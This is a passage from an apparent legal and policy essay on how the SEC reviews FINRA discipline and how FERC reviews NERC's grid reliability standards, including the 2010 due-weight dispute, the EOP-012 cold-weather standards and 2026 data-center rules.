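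The decision surprised lawyers who follow these appeals. In ThinkAdvisor's *In Rare Move, SEC Overturns a FINRA Bar Over Test Taking* (2025), Nick Morgan, who founded an advocacy group for investor choice, said that SEC orders don't normally weigh circumstantial evidence with such nuance. He took it as a sign that the current SEC would not "rubber-stamp" FINRA's discipline. Another lawyer called a dissent in this kind of case extremely rare. The SEC's opinion does cite precedents for the outcome, though. After setting aside some of the findings, the SEC reduced a bar to a suspension in a 2008 case and reduced a suspension and a fine in a 2012 case.

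Such cases are poor evidence of how often the SEC disagrees with FINRA, because many penalties never reach the SEC. FINRA's complaint in the Newport Coast case named the firm and seven people. Two settled, three defaulted, and two fought the charges inside FINRA and then gave up. Only the firm appealed to the SEC, and by then it was out of business and no longer disputed the violations.

FINRA's appeals council can raise a penalty as well as lower it. In the Seventh Circuit's *Carl M. Birkelbach v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2014), the head of a brokerage firm failed to supervise a broker who made over a million dollars in commissions from one inexperienced customer's account. A FINRA panel suspended Birkelbach, the firm's head, from two supervisory roles for six months and fined him $25,000. He appealed, and the council found the penalty "wholly insufficient" and barred him for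 life. The SEC and the court upheld the bar. A broker therefore risks a heavier penalty by appealing within FINRA, but not by appealing further to the SEC.

### When FINRA is too lenient

A person can appeal to the SEC only if FINRA has acted against them, such as by punishing them or refusing them membership. If FINRA drops a charge, the SEC cannot review that decision under section 19(d), either at someone's request or on its own motion.

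This limit proved important in a case against Southeast Investments, a small brokerage firm, and Frank Black. FINRA found that they had failed to keep certain emails, testified falsely and produced fabricated documents. In December 2023 the SEC upheld the email findings but set aside the others and remanded them to FINRA, suggesting that the new proceedings might include cross-examining four witnesses. FINRA could compel only one of the four to testify. It dismissed the remanded charges in June 2025 without a new hearing, citing the missing witnesses among its reasons.

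The SEC's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and Reissuing Previous Opinion and Order* (2026) explains that the SEC could not review this dismissal, even to affirm it, because FINRA had imposed no penalty. The remand had also delayed court review of the email findings, which the SEC considered finished. A federal appeals court had refused to hear a challenge to those findings while the other charges were still before FINRA, so in January 2026 the SEC reissued its 2023 decision on the emails to let a court review it. FINRA's appeals council had first ruled on the case in May 2019, more than six years earlier.

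In both this case and Lykos's, FINRA struggled partly because it could not compel outsiders to testify. A private body may understand its industry well but lack a government's power to collect evidence from people outside it.

Under section 19(h), the SEC can punish an SRO for leniency. It can censure the SRO, limit its activities or revoke its registration if the SRO failed to enforce the rules and had no reasonable excuse. But this does not reopen the case that the SRO dropped.

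### Suspensions that are not punishments

FINRA can also suspend someone to make them pay a debt. The SEC reviews such indefinite suspensions under section 19(f), which also covers refusals of membership and limits on access to an SRO's services. It considers whether the stated grounds "exist in fact," whether the SRO followed its own rules, and whether those rules and their application are consistent with the Act. It also considers whether the action unnecessarily burdens competition. Under section 19(f), the SEC does not consider whether the action is excessive or oppressive, and it cannot reduce the action. It either dismisses the appeal or sets the action aside.

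Keith Sequeira, a broker at Wells Fargo, borrowed nearly $50,000 from the firm before it fired him. In 2014, FINRA arbitrators ordered him to pay the firm $78,462.56 plus interest. He sued to cancel the award but never properly served the papers on the firm, and a New Jersey court dismissed the case. In 2016, a FINRA hearing officer suspended him for not paying and criticized his "unethical dilatory conduct." The suspension would become a permanent bar unless he paid, settled or filed for bankruptcy within 30 days.

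The SEC could not tell from this whether FINRA was punishing Sequeira or pressing him to pay, so it did not know which test to apply. In 2017 it remanded the case for an explanation. FINRA replied that it only wanted him to pay, and it removed the automatic bar. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Keith Patrick Sequeira* (2019) accepted FINRA's explanation and applied section 19(f).

Sequeira agreed that the award existed and that he had not paid it. FINRA's bylaws protect people who have asked a court to cancel an award, as long as the court has not denied the request. Sequeira argued that the court had never denied his request, because it dismissed the case without ruling on the merits. The SEC answered that the bylaws do not require a ruling on the merits, and that if they did, anyone could avoid paying by filing a lawsuit and neglecting it.

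He also said that the arbitrators had no right to hear the dispute and that the suspension had taken away his livelihood. The SEC refused to reopen the award because he should have challenged it in court. It also noted that he could end the suspension at any time by paying.

The SEC describes the two tests as similar, and Sequeira did not argue that the choice between them decided his case. But FINRA largely determined which test applied by rewriting its own decision, which gives an SRO some influence over how closely the SEC examines it. The SEC limited that influence by looking at the terms of the suspension as well as FINRA's description of it.

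### Courts defer more to the SEC than the SEC does to FINRA

A broker who loses at the SEC faces a harder test in court. In Birkelbach's case, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that it must accept the SEC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. It will change the penalty only if the SEC abused its discretion. When Sequeira appealed, the Third Circuit said the SEC abuses its discretion if a penalty is "palpably disproportionate to the violation" or if the SEC fails to give meaningful reasons for it (FindLaw, *Keith P. Sequeira v. Securities & Exchange Commission*). The court ruled against Sequeira in June 2020.

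The difference could have decided Lykos's case. If the SEC had agreed with FINRA that he received help, a court would have asked only whether a reasonable person could reach that conclusion from the evidence. Two FINRA tribunals had already reached it, so a court might well have upheld the finding. Lykos's best chance of having someone reweigh the facts was therefore at the SEC.

Courts can still require the SEC to give better reasons for upholding a penalty, as they did with its reviews of rules. John Saad worked for an insurance company's brokerage firm. In 2006 he used forged receipts to claim expenses for a business trip to Memphis that he never took, and he charged the firm for a cellphone he had bought for a woman at another company. After he was caught, he misled investigators for months. FINRA barred him for life, and the SEC upheld the bar.

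In 2013 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the SEC had ignored possible reasons for leniency, including that Saad's employer had already fired him. The SEC considered them and upheld the bar again. The D.C. Circuit's *Saad v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017) found this weighing reasonable but sent the case back on another question. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that SEC orders making wrongdoers give up their profits count as penalties under a federal time limit. Saad argued that his bar was likewise a punishment rather than a way to protect investors. The D.C. Circuit wanted the SEC to say first whether the Supreme Court's ruling mattered to his case. The SEC said it did not, and in 2020 the court agreed and left the bar in place, fourteen years into the dispute.

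### Penalties on the power grid

FERC can review an electricity penalty before it takes effect, during the waiting period after NERC files its notice of penalty. If the company doesn't ask for a review and FERC doesn't start one, the penalty stands without an opinion from FERC on whether NERC got the facts right. Lykos's bar, by contrast, took effect the day FINRA's appeals council ruled.

If FERC takes up a case, its powers resemble the SEC's in several ways. It can decide on NERC's record or send the case back, and its review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. But the electricity statute allows FERC to "modify" a penalty, without limiting it to reductions, and FERC can also fine a company directly. The statute's "due weight" instruction does not mention penalties.

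A court can overturn a fine on legal grounds even after FERC approves it. NERC fined the Southwestern Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power, and FERC upheld the fine. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit overturned it because Congress had not clearly allowed such fines against the federal government.

Many violations on the grid are minor, and a full notice of penalty for each would take a lot of work for little benefit. Since the early 2010s, FERC has therefore let NERC sort violations by risk. Serious violations still get a full notice. NERC can report less serious ones together in a spreadsheet, with or without fines. It can treat violations that pose minimal risk as "compliance exceptions," which means it records the problem and makes sure the company fixes it, but imposes no penalty.

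FERC can still object to how NERC has classified a violation, and FERC staff check samples of the minor cases. FERC can therefore find out whether NERC is too lenient with companies. The SEC cannot learn this about FINRA from appeals, because a broker whom FINRA has treated leniently has no reason to appeal.

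## How FERC reviews a NERC standard: the first mandatory rules and the dispute of 2010

FERC reviews NERC's standards much more closely than most of the penalties NERC imposes. In 2007 it approved the first mandatory standards for the US grid while ordering hundreds of changes to them. In 2010, NERC and a coalition of seven industry groups accused FERC of trying to write the standards itself. Much of the dispute was over the meaning of "due weight," which Congress had never defined.

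### What the statute allows

Section 215(d) of the Federal Power Act, found in the U.S. Code under *Electric reliability*, governs FERC's review. NERC must file every new or changed standard with FERC, and the standard takes effect only if FERC approves it. FERC may approve only standards that are just, reasonable, free of undue favoritism and in the public interest. First and Faugust point out that Congress assembled this test from older parts of the Act that did not concern reliability, such as the rules on electricity rates.

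Under section 215(d), FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but must not defer to NERC on competition. It can remand a standard or issue a directive, but it cannot rewrite the text. Unlike the securities law, section 215(d) sets no deadline for FERC's decision, and a standard never takes effect by default.

If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must remand the whole standard, meaning send it back to NERC. For example, NERC asked to drop two requirements from a standard on equipment ratings. In 2020 FERC agreed with NERC about one but was not persuaded about the other, so it had to remand the whole standard.

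The split between technical content and competition is hard to apply because one standard can involve both. The utility CenterPoint gave FERC an example. Generators can help keep the grid's voltage steady by supplying reactive power, but this can leave them with less ordinary power to sell. A standard that requires them to supply it is a technical rule about voltage that also costs some companies money. NERC's engineers probably know more than FERC about voltage, but many of the people who vote on NERC's standards work for companies that stand to gain or lose money from them.

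FERC declined to define competition or to adopt a general formula for weighing it against reliability. It said it would decide case by case.

### What FERC said "due weight" meant

FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006), known as Order 672, explained how FERC would use its new powers. NERC and many power companies wanted FERC to defer to any standard produced by a sound process. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits open, consensus-based processes for writing technical standards, had approved NERC's process. Some companies asked FERC to presume that such standards were lawful, and others said it should remand a standard only if the process had clearly failed.

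FERC refused both requests. It said a good process was "no guarantee" that a standard would be fair or leave competition unharmed, even if the standard worked technically. It also denied that due weight meant a presumption in NERC's favor. FERC agreed with Oklahoma's utility regulators that the body with the expertise should support its own proposal. NERC therefore has to justify each standard, much as an SRO has to show the SEC that a rule change is lawful.

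FERC then said that a standard should have a specific goal and a technically sound way to reach it, and that companies should be able to tell whether they are complying. The standard does not have to reflect the best practice available, and it can take cost into account. If NERC trades reliability off against something else, such as protecting the environment, it should explain how.

FERC warned most sharply against standards set at the "lowest common denominator." When companies with different practices have to agree on a rule, the easiest choice is one that the laxest company already meets. FERC wrote that it would "not hesitate to remand" such a standard if it left the grid poorly protected. It also claimed the power to set deadlines for NERC's revisions, and said that missing one would break the law.

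### The first mandatory standards

NERC submitted 107 standards, which had grown out of the industry's earlier voluntary rules. FERC ruled on them in 2007 in Order 693. According to First and Faugust, FERC approved 83, remanded none, and held the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. It also ordered NERC to change 56 of the 83 approved standards, in more than 330 directives.

One commenter objected that this was conditional approval, which the statute does not mention. FERC answered that it was taking two separate steps, each of which the statute allowed. It approved a standard, which companies then had to obey, and ordered NERC to prepare a better one. This avoids much of the difficulty with remands, because a flawed standard can protect the grid while NERC works on its replacement.

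FERC said that if it suggested a particular fix in a directive, NERC could offer a different one that met the same concern as efficiently and effectively. In the truck bridge example, the official could approve the 20-ton limit for now and order the engineers to deal with the inspection report they had ignored. The engineers could respond by commissioning a new inspection, if they showed that it would settle the matter equally well.

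Moot points out that NERC had invited many of the more than 330 directives, so their number does not necessarily show a lack of deference. NERC had told FERC that "significant improvements" to the standards were "essential" and that it planned to make them over the next few years. It mainly asked FERC to set objectives and leave the wording to NERC. FERC also accepted NERC's position on several policy questions, including a six-month transition in which only more serious violations would lead to fines. Neither NERC nor any major company asked FERC to reconsider the order.

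### Trees and power lines

FERC also yielded to NERC on an important technical question about standard FAC-003, which covers how companies keep trees and other plants clear of their power lines. Trees touching lines had helped cause the 2003 blackout, which cut off power to more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

In May 2006 FERC's staff suggested that the proposed standard was too lax and put forward an alternative. NERC described the large body of technical work behind its own version. It called the staff's alternative "an extreme measure" that would impose an "exorbitant and unnecessary burden." Moot reports that the commissioners sided with NERC against their own staff. In their 2006 proposal for Order 693, they wrote that they were "giving due weight to the technical expertise of the ERO." (ERO, for Electric Reliability Organization, is the statute's name for the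 role that NERC fills.)

FERC continued to ask for evidence. When it approved a revised version of the standard in 2013, it ordered NERC to arrange tests and report the results. First and Faugust write that no contact with trees has caused a cascading blackout in the past twenty years. The worst incident, in 2007, cut power to about 40,000 customers. They acknowledge that the good record of the mandatory standards may be partly due to "sheer luck."

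### How voters blocked a directive

Relations between FERC and NERC got steadily worse after 2007. FERC's staff thought the industry volunteers who drafted standards were misreading FERC's directives, and the volunteers found the staff inflexible. FERC also complained that NERC was slow. The worst clash was over FAC-008, a standard on how companies rate the capacity of their equipment.

A power line has many components, such as cables and switches, and can safely carry only as much power as its weakest component allows. In Order 693, FERC had directed NERC to make companies identify the weakest component of each line. For critical lines, companies would also have to calculate how much more the line could carry if that component were no longer the limit. Some companies objected that this would help people trade power and had little to do with reliability. FERC replied that operators make better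 decisions when they know what is limiting a line. Nobody asked for a rehearing, which is required before a lawsuit.

A NERC team drafted the requirement. When voters repeated the objection, the team replied that it was too late to challenge FERC and that the team had to comply with the directive unless doing so would harm reliability. In November 2008 the draft won 70.01 percent of the weighted vote, just above the two-thirds it needed. But some opponents had attached comments to their votes, so NERC's rules required a second ballot. In December support fell to 57.37 percent and the project ended. NERC then wrote a new draft without the requirement, which its board approved in May 2010.

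Because a standard needed two-thirds of the vote, a little over a third of the voters could block one that FERC had lawfully ordered. FERC had anticipated this problem in 2006, when it certified NERC and asked about the rule. NERC replied that the industry often adopted standards that not everyone liked, and FERC temporarily accepted the rule. In March 2010, FERC ordered NERC to change its procedures so that a vote could no longer prevent NERC from responding to a directive.

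### Two proposals that did not mention due weight

That order was one of nine that FERC issued on March 18, 2010. Moot wrote that together they could be read as "a vote of no confidence" in self-regulation. He was particularly struck by two proposals to overrule NERC, because FERC did not discuss deference or due weight in either of them.

One concerned TPL-002, a standard under which planners check that the grid could withstand the loss of any single element. NERC and FERC disagreed about how much backup the grid's relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment, had to have in these studies. FERC proposed to reject the reading of the standard that NERC had approved and put forward its own. Moot had reason to worry, because an agency that picks the meaning of a standard comes close to rewriting it.

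FERC's other proposal was to remand BAL-004, the standard on how operators correct electric clocks that drift when the grid's frequency strays. Until then, FERC had usually approved flawed standards and ordered changes rather than remanding them outright.

Neither proposal seems to have ended in a remand. First and Faugust counted every remand up to their 2025 article, and neither proposal is on their list. They list a 2012 remand of TPL-002, but it concerned a provision that let companies plan to cut off some customers after a single failure. FERC found that provision vague and unenforceable.

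### NERC can choose how to respond, but not whether

NERC and the industry groups asked FERC to reconsider its order about voting. They argued that Congress had rejected a bill that would have let FERC write the standards, and that a directive NERC could not refuse would have the same effect. NERC and Canadian utilities added that Canada's provinces had agreed to work with an independent international body. They warned that if FERC took control of the standards, Canada might end up with different ones for the same connected grid.

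FERC denied the requests that September in its *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010). The commissioners agreed that they could not dictate what a standard contained, and said they had never tried to. They said NERC had to respond to a directive but could choose how.

Their reasoning relied on the statute's wording. FERC can order a new standard "if the Commission considers" one appropriate, so FERC decides whether a problem needs a standard. It gives due weight to NERC's expertise later, when it reviews the content of NERC's proposal. NERC can contest a directive by commenting on it, asking for a rehearing and going to court. Once it has lost or let the deadline pass, it must submit something that meets FERC's concern.

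A group of Georgia companies had tried to show that FERC used to think otherwise. They quoted Order 693 as requiring only that "[the Commission's] comments receive consideration." FERC pointed out that the companies had added the words in brackets. The original sentence was about other commenters' suggestions, which NERC only had to consider.

FERC again declined to define due weight. But it said that NERC must explain a standard's benefits and technical basis, because otherwise there would be "nothing in the record for the Commission to give due weight to." It also said that it should support each of its own directives with a clear technical reason.

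FERC then gave several pages of reasons for the FAC-008 directive. NERC had argued that FERC's original justification, "transparency," was a term from markets rather than engineering. FERC replied with the example of a line whose weakest component can take an overload for a short time. An operator might reasonably allow the overload, but if the next weakest component is nearly as weak, it could trip the line out of service and perhaps start a cascade. Operators who know about the second component beforehand can make a different plan. FERC admitted that the same information could help traders, but said a requirement can serve both purposes.

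In 2011 FERC approved a new procedure, written by NERC, for cases where the usual process does not produce an adequate response to a directive. NERC's board can send the draft back with instructions, or hold a technical conference followed by another vote that needs only 60 percent to pass. It can also have NERC's managers or a committee draft a standard that complies. The board did not use any of these powers until 2024.

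### The western reserve standard

FERC did carry out another of its March 2010 proposals, against a standard from the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability in 14 western states, two Canadian provinces and part of Mexico. On paper, the standard was unusually well protected. Because it covered the whole western grid, NERC had to presume it was sound unless someone showed otherwise, and FERC had to give due weight to WECC's expertise as well as NERC's.

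Grid operators keep spare capacity ready in case they suddenly lose a power plant or a major line. After they use it, the grid is exposed until they restore that capacity. Western operators had 60 minutes to do this. WECC wanted to give them 90, which was already the limit in NERC's continent-wide standard.

FERC remanded the standard that October in *Version One Regional Reliability Standard for Resource and Demand Balancing* (2010). The commissioners found that WECC's own data pointed to an unreasonable risk of a second major failure before the reserves were restored. WECC had sent more data after the March proposal and argued that the new standard took better account of wind and solar power. But the industry was divided. Puget Sound, a utility, complained that WECC was relying on only eight hours of data, and two other companies also called the evidence insufficient.

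FERC said that it had given due weight to WECC's expertise as it appeared in the filings, but that the support was still inadequate. It found that WECC had not shown 90 minutes to be safe in the West, where companies were already meeting a stricter limit, but it did not rule out that 90 minutes could be safe.

This decision comes closest of any in the dispute to reviewing an AI developer's risk determination, because WECC had in effect forecast that a rare event was unlikely enough to accept. FERC compared WECC's conclusion with WECC's data, without making its own forecast, and sent the standard back because the two did not match. In the FAC-003 case, NERC had the technical work to support its position, and FERC accepted that position. Due weight seems to help an SRO only when it has shown the technical work behind its position.

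### Should FERC accept any rational standard?

Moot thought FERC should defer more to NERC. He had been FERC's general counsel when it issued some of the early orders, and had since represented electric utilities. He proposed that FERC treat NERC as courts treat agencies under the hard-look test from the airbag case. If NERC gave a rational explanation for a standard, FERC would approve it without changes, even if it would have decided differently on its own.

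Moot argued that FERC was already doing something similar with the natural gas industry. In 1996 it adopted, unchanged, all 40 business standards that a private body had written for that industry. It said that the industry's consensus deserved "great weight" and that "there can be no perfect or correct solution." It accepted 148 of 150 changes in a later batch. The comparison has some force, but a blackout hurts millions of people who took no part in writing the standards, while a poor billing practice mainly hurts the companies that agreed to it.

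Moot also wanted NERC to provide a short summary of the issues and alternatives, plus a technical report for important standards. The file for a standard could run to 500 pages of drafts, comments and replies without any clear account of why the drafters had made their choices. Under his proposal, FERC would issue directives only for major flaws and for subjects that no standard covered. He thought each directive to change a standard was in effect a decision not to defer, and that hundreds of them would wear down both organizations.

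Moot acknowledged the objection that courts defer to agencies partly because judges are not engineers, whereas FERC has its own engineers and a legal duty to oversee reliability. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about this, but he still thought NERC and the industry together knew more than FERC.

The text of the statute also counts against Moot's test. Congress told FERC to determine for itself that a standard is just, reasonable and in the public interest. The D.C. Circuit later sent back the options clearing house's capital plan because the SEC had left a similar finding to the SRO. FERC could avoid that mistake by critically reviewing NERC's analysis. But under Moot's test, it would have to approve a rationally explained standard even if it concluded that the standard left the grid too exposed. That would give NERC a good deal more than the due weight Congress asked for.

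Moot thought it was to NERC's credit that the companies bound by a standard can vote on it, along with state governments and large customers. But those companies also pay to comply, which is why FERC worried that the standards would reflect the lowest common denominator.

His test might not have changed the best-known results. NERC would still have won on FAC-003, and the western reserve standard would probably still have failed, since a court can reject an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. The test would have made the most difference to directives that FERC attached to standards it approved. In a later order, FERC said it could give due weight to NERC's expertise and still find a specific problem that NERC had to address.

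### Twenty years of practice

FERC still relies on its orders from 2006, 2007 and 2010, according to First and Faugust, who work on reliability in its general counsel's office but wrote in a personal capacity. Even so, it moved some way toward Moot's advice about directives, issuing fewer after 2010. By March 2016 it had issued 819 in all, and NERC had dealt with all but 46. In 2012 FERC invited NERC to suggest unnecessary requirements that could be removed. The next year FERC approved the removal of 34 and withdrew 41 of its outstanding directives.

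FERC has rarely refused NERC's proposals outright. First and Faugust count remands of three standards, three interpretations of standards and one definition. The number of refusals greatly understates FERC's influence, as it does the SEC's. When FERC disagrees with NERC, it usually approves the standard and orders a better one, which NERC can take years to deliver.

FERC has also ordered standards on subjects that NERC had not covered, including solar storms, physical attacks on important facilities, and the security of suppliers. First and Faugust infer that FERC does this when a threat is serious and NERC seems unlikely to deal with it in time.

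They think the balance has worked fairly well, as in a recent case involving solar, wind and battery plants. These plants connect to the grid through electronic inverters, and at least a dozen NERC reports described groups of them cutting out together after a fault. Many were too small for NERC's standards to apply. In 2022 FERC decided that NERC was moving too slowly and ordered it to plan how to cover plants that mattered in combination. NERC chose the size and voltage thresholds, and estimated that its standards would then cover about 97.5 percent of such plants on the high-voltage grid. Critics said the voltage threshold was low enough to include local equipment outside FERC's authority. FERC sided with NERC, citing its detailed analysis.

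First and Faugust describe this as FERC pushing NERC while also being cautious. They see the 2010 orders similarly, as a controversial step that clarified everyone's role, whereas Moot saw FERC undermining the body it was supposed to supervise. They and Moot agree that FERC cannot defer to expertise that NERC has not explained, but they disagree about how much freedom FERC should keep once NERC has explained it well.

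## What review costs in time: the cold-weather standards, 2021 to 2025

EOP-012, the standard for keeping power plants running in extreme cold, shows how long it can take to replace a flawed standard with a better one. FERC approved the third and latest version in September 2025, four years and seven months after the freeze that prompted the standard.

### The freeze and the warnings before it

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze power plants across Texas and the South Central states. Grid operators ran so short of power that they cut customers off to keep the system from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died. It was the largest deliberate power cutoff in US history, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024).

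FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies opened a joint inquiry on February 16, during the emergency. That November they published 28 recommendations. They found that frozen equipment at power plants was the leading cause of the outages, followed by problems with natural gas supplies.

Cold weather had strained the grid in 2011, 2014 and 2018, so the industry had plenty of warning. First and Faugust recount that NERC began work on a cold-weather standard after 2011, then dropped it when one of its committees ranked extreme weather a "low priority" and decided that voluntary guidelines were enough. They call this one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps." Even after a 2019 report on the previous year's cold spell, a third of the plant owners and operators who answered a survey had made no provision for winter. NERC does not deserve all the blame, because FERC could have ordered a standard at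 any point in those years.

### Three versions of one standard

NERC filed its first cold-weather rules four months after the freeze, but it had written them in response to the 2018 event. They required plant owners to have a winter plan, inspect their equipment every year, train staff and tell grid operators how cold it could get before a plant stopped working. FERC approved them without ordering changes. EOP-012 went further and required plants to be able to run in the cold.

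| Date | Step | Full months since the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | NERC files its first cold-weather rules | 4 |
| August 2021 | FERC approves them | 6 |
| November 2021 | The joint inquiry reports | 9 |
| October 2022 | NERC files EOP-012-1 | 20 |
| February 2023 | FERC approves it and orders changes within 12 months | 24 |
| February 2024 | NERC files EOP-012-2 | 36 |
| June 2024 | FERC approves it and orders five changes within nine months | 40 |
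| October 2024 | EOP-012-2 takes effect | 43 |
| April 2025 | NERC files EOP-012-3 | 49 |
| September 2025 | FERC approves it and orders regular reports | 55 |
| October 2025 | EOP-012-3 takes effect | 55 |

Under the first version, each owner had to calculate an extreme temperature for its plant from local weather records. New plants had to be able to run at that temperature for 12 hours, and existing plants for one hour. An owner could avoid adding freeze protection by declaring a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint, but the standard did not define those words.

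FERC's February 2023 order approved this version but found several weaknesses. The standard defined the plants it covered so loosely that many might be left out. The one-hour requirement for existing plants was too short, and their owners had 60 months to meet it. Owners who had to fix a problem had no deadline for doing so. The standard also let any owner claim a constraint and did not assign anyone to check the claim. FERC told NERC to take into account that the industry had known about the danger since at least 2011.

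Some companies argued that FERC should first guarantee they could recover their costs. FERC replied that cost recovery belonged in other proceedings. Others argued that the standard went beyond the statute, which does not allow standards that require new generating capacity. FERC answered that protecting an existing plant from freezing adds no capacity.

NERC filed the second version exactly 12 months after the order. It gave owners of existing plants 12 months, instead of 60, to meet the temperature requirement or write a plan for doing so. Owners had 24 months to carry out plans for work on existing equipment, and 48 months if the plant needed new equipment. The second version also defined a constraint, partly by whether an owner could add the protection "at a reasonable cost consistent with good business practices."

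The ISO/RTO Council, which represents regional grid operators, protested that plant owners could still excuse themselves. NERC answered that if compliance cost too much, owners might choose not to run their plants in cold weather, which would leave the grid with even less power. It asked FERC to give due weight to its drafting team's expertise.

FERC agreed that some costs could be excessive and that owners should not have to install unproven technology. But it said NERC was not in a good position to judge a company's economic choices, and it wanted criteria that were "objective, unambiguous, and auditable." NERC planned to check constraints through audits, but it audited only a handful of plant owners each year. FERC also objected to the time allowed for repairs. An owner whose plant had frozen could take about 30 months to fix it, or 54 months if it needed new equipment, which would span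 at least four more winters.

| | EOP-012-1 | EOP-012-2 | EOP-012-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a constraint | Undefined | Defined, but partly by "reasonable cost" | A list of circumstances |
| Who checks it | Nobody named | Auditors, afterwards | Usually a regional body, which must approve it |
| Deadline for repairing a plant that froze | None | About 30 or 54 months | Before the following December |

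An owner that declared a constraint was judging its own claim, much as an AI developer does when it decides that its safeguards are sufficient. FERC wanted NERC to define the acceptable grounds in advance and ensure that someone outside the company checked each claim. FERC did not offer to make those judgments itself.

The third version did both. It also required owners to review each constraint every three years instead of every five. The grid operators and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, still thought two of the listed circumstances were subjective. These cover cases where the cost of freeze protection would make an owner retire a plant early or cancel a new one. FERC, which had suggested similar examples in 2024, left both in.

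By then, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025), letting companies comply without expecting another revision was worth more than the small improvements the critics wanted. Instead of ordering more changes, FERC told NERC to report every two years until 2034 on how many constraints owners had declared, why the regional bodies had approved them, and how they affected reliability. FERC also wanted to know whether owners, who had up to 36 months under the standard, were too slow to fix similar plants after one froze.

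### Where the time went

Work on the standards was with NERC and the industry for about 42 of the 55 months between the freeze and the last approval, and with FERC for about 13. FERC took between three and a half and five and a half months to review each version of EOP-012. The first version took 20 months to reach FERC, but for nine of those months the joint inquiry was still establishing what had gone wrong.

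Drafting is slow because the industry has to write the text and vote for it, and a failed vote means another draft and another ballot. Severe weather can arrive before the process ends. Winter Storm Elliott knocked out power plants in December 2022, while FERC was reviewing the first version of EOP-012.

Companies get time to comply after a standard is approved, which adds to the delay. The second version took effect in October 2024, 43 months after the freeze, but the temperature requirement for existing plants began a year later. An owner who finished a plan in October 2025 would have until October 2029 to install new equipment, more than eight and a half years after the freeze. Regional bodies can allow more time.

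Some of this time is hard to avoid. NERC pointed out that a company with many plants cannot easily upgrade them all at once. A related standard, EOP-011-4, requires grid operators to identify the gas facilities that supply power plants, so that they do not cut power to those facilities in an emergency. Nobody objected to the standard, but FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) describes a 30-month period for complying with the main new duties. NERC said that electricity and gas companies would need to communicate extensively to determine which facilities were critical.

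### Why FERC did not send the standard back

The ISO/RTO Council asked FERC to remand the second version. FERC refused because a remand would have let the first version, which it had already approved, take effect in October 2024 with its undefined constraints. By approving the second version, FERC put a better standard into force on the same date. Remanding the first version in 2023 would have been worse, because there was no earlier version of EOP-012 to take its place.

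A remand would probably not have been faster, because NERC would have had to go through drafting and voting whether FERC sent the standard back or approved it with directives.

The main drawback of approving a flawed standard is that companies have to prepare for rules they know will change. The second version of the cold-weather standard replaced the first before the first took effect, and the third replaced the second after a year. A company might reasonably put off expensive work until the rules stop changing, which would defeat the purpose of approving them early.

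### Deadlines and special powers

FERC's deadlines seem to have sped up NERC's work. NERC took 12 months to produce the second version and nine and a half to produce the third, which it filed two weeks after the original nine-month deadline. Revising a standard is easier than writing one, so the deadlines may not fully explain the faster pace.

Companies can still vote no when there is a deadline. T&D World's *NERC Files Proposed Reliability Standard EOP-012-3* (2025) reported that two drafts of the third version failed to win approval. In January 2025 NERC's board invoked Section 321 of its rules, the special procedure that FERC had approved in 2011 after voters blocked the equipment-ratings directive. NERC's Standards Committee then helped finish the draft. The board had used the procedure only once before, in 2024.

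In 2023 FERC approved changes that gave NERC's leadership more power to cut short the usual process for developing standards. *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development*, an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a new Section 322, which lets NERC's board order a standard on its own initiative if the usual process has failed to produce one and the board considers it essential for reliability. The board can then have the standard written under the special procedure in Section 321. Other changes let NERC's Standards Committee end a project that has no prospect of consensus. FERC asked for a report within 18 months on whether the new rules were working.

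NERC expected to lose its accreditation from the American National Standards Institute because of these changes, so it dropped its commitment to maintaining that accreditation. If NERC's leaders write more standards without the industry's agreement, NERC's open process becomes a weaker reason for FERC to defer to it. Companies can still comment when a standard reaches FERC, but Morgan Lewis warns that they may find it harder to win changes at that stage.

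### Data centers in 2026

Data centers have since become another urgent problem for FERC and NERC, because when a grid disturbance makes many of them disconnect at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize the system. On July 16, 2026, FERC directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centers and other large computing sites (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). Six days later, data centers in Northern Virginia using a combined 3.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of four nuclear reactors, dropped off the grid. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland 2026) described it as the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator.

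The proposed standards passed their final ballot by mid-October, so this time the industry's vote did not delay them. They would cover computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

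NERC therefore filed about four months after FERC's order, compared with 12 months for the second version of EOP-012 and nine and a half for the third. This comparison probably overstates how much faster the new process is, because a final ballot within three months suggests that NERC had started drafting before the order. Still, drafting and voting took most of the time in the cold-weather case, and they went much faster here. If FERC takes as long as it did with EOP-012, it will rule between about March and May 2027, and data-center owners may then get more time to comply.

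## Why the government must have the last word: the Alpine and horseracing cases

Congress can choose how closely an agency supervises a private rule-maker, but the Constitution sets a minimum. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a public authority. Federal judges have recently used this doctrine to stop FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision and to rule against parts of a horseracing law. If Congress makes an agency defer too much to a private body, the whole arrangement can be unlawful.

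### Two coal laws

The leading cases came from two 1930s attempts to rescue the coal industry. Under a 1935 law, companies that mined more than two-thirds of the nation's coal could agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners. The other companies in the program then had to follow the agreement. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting to giving private people power over others in the same business, whose interests were often opposed to their own.

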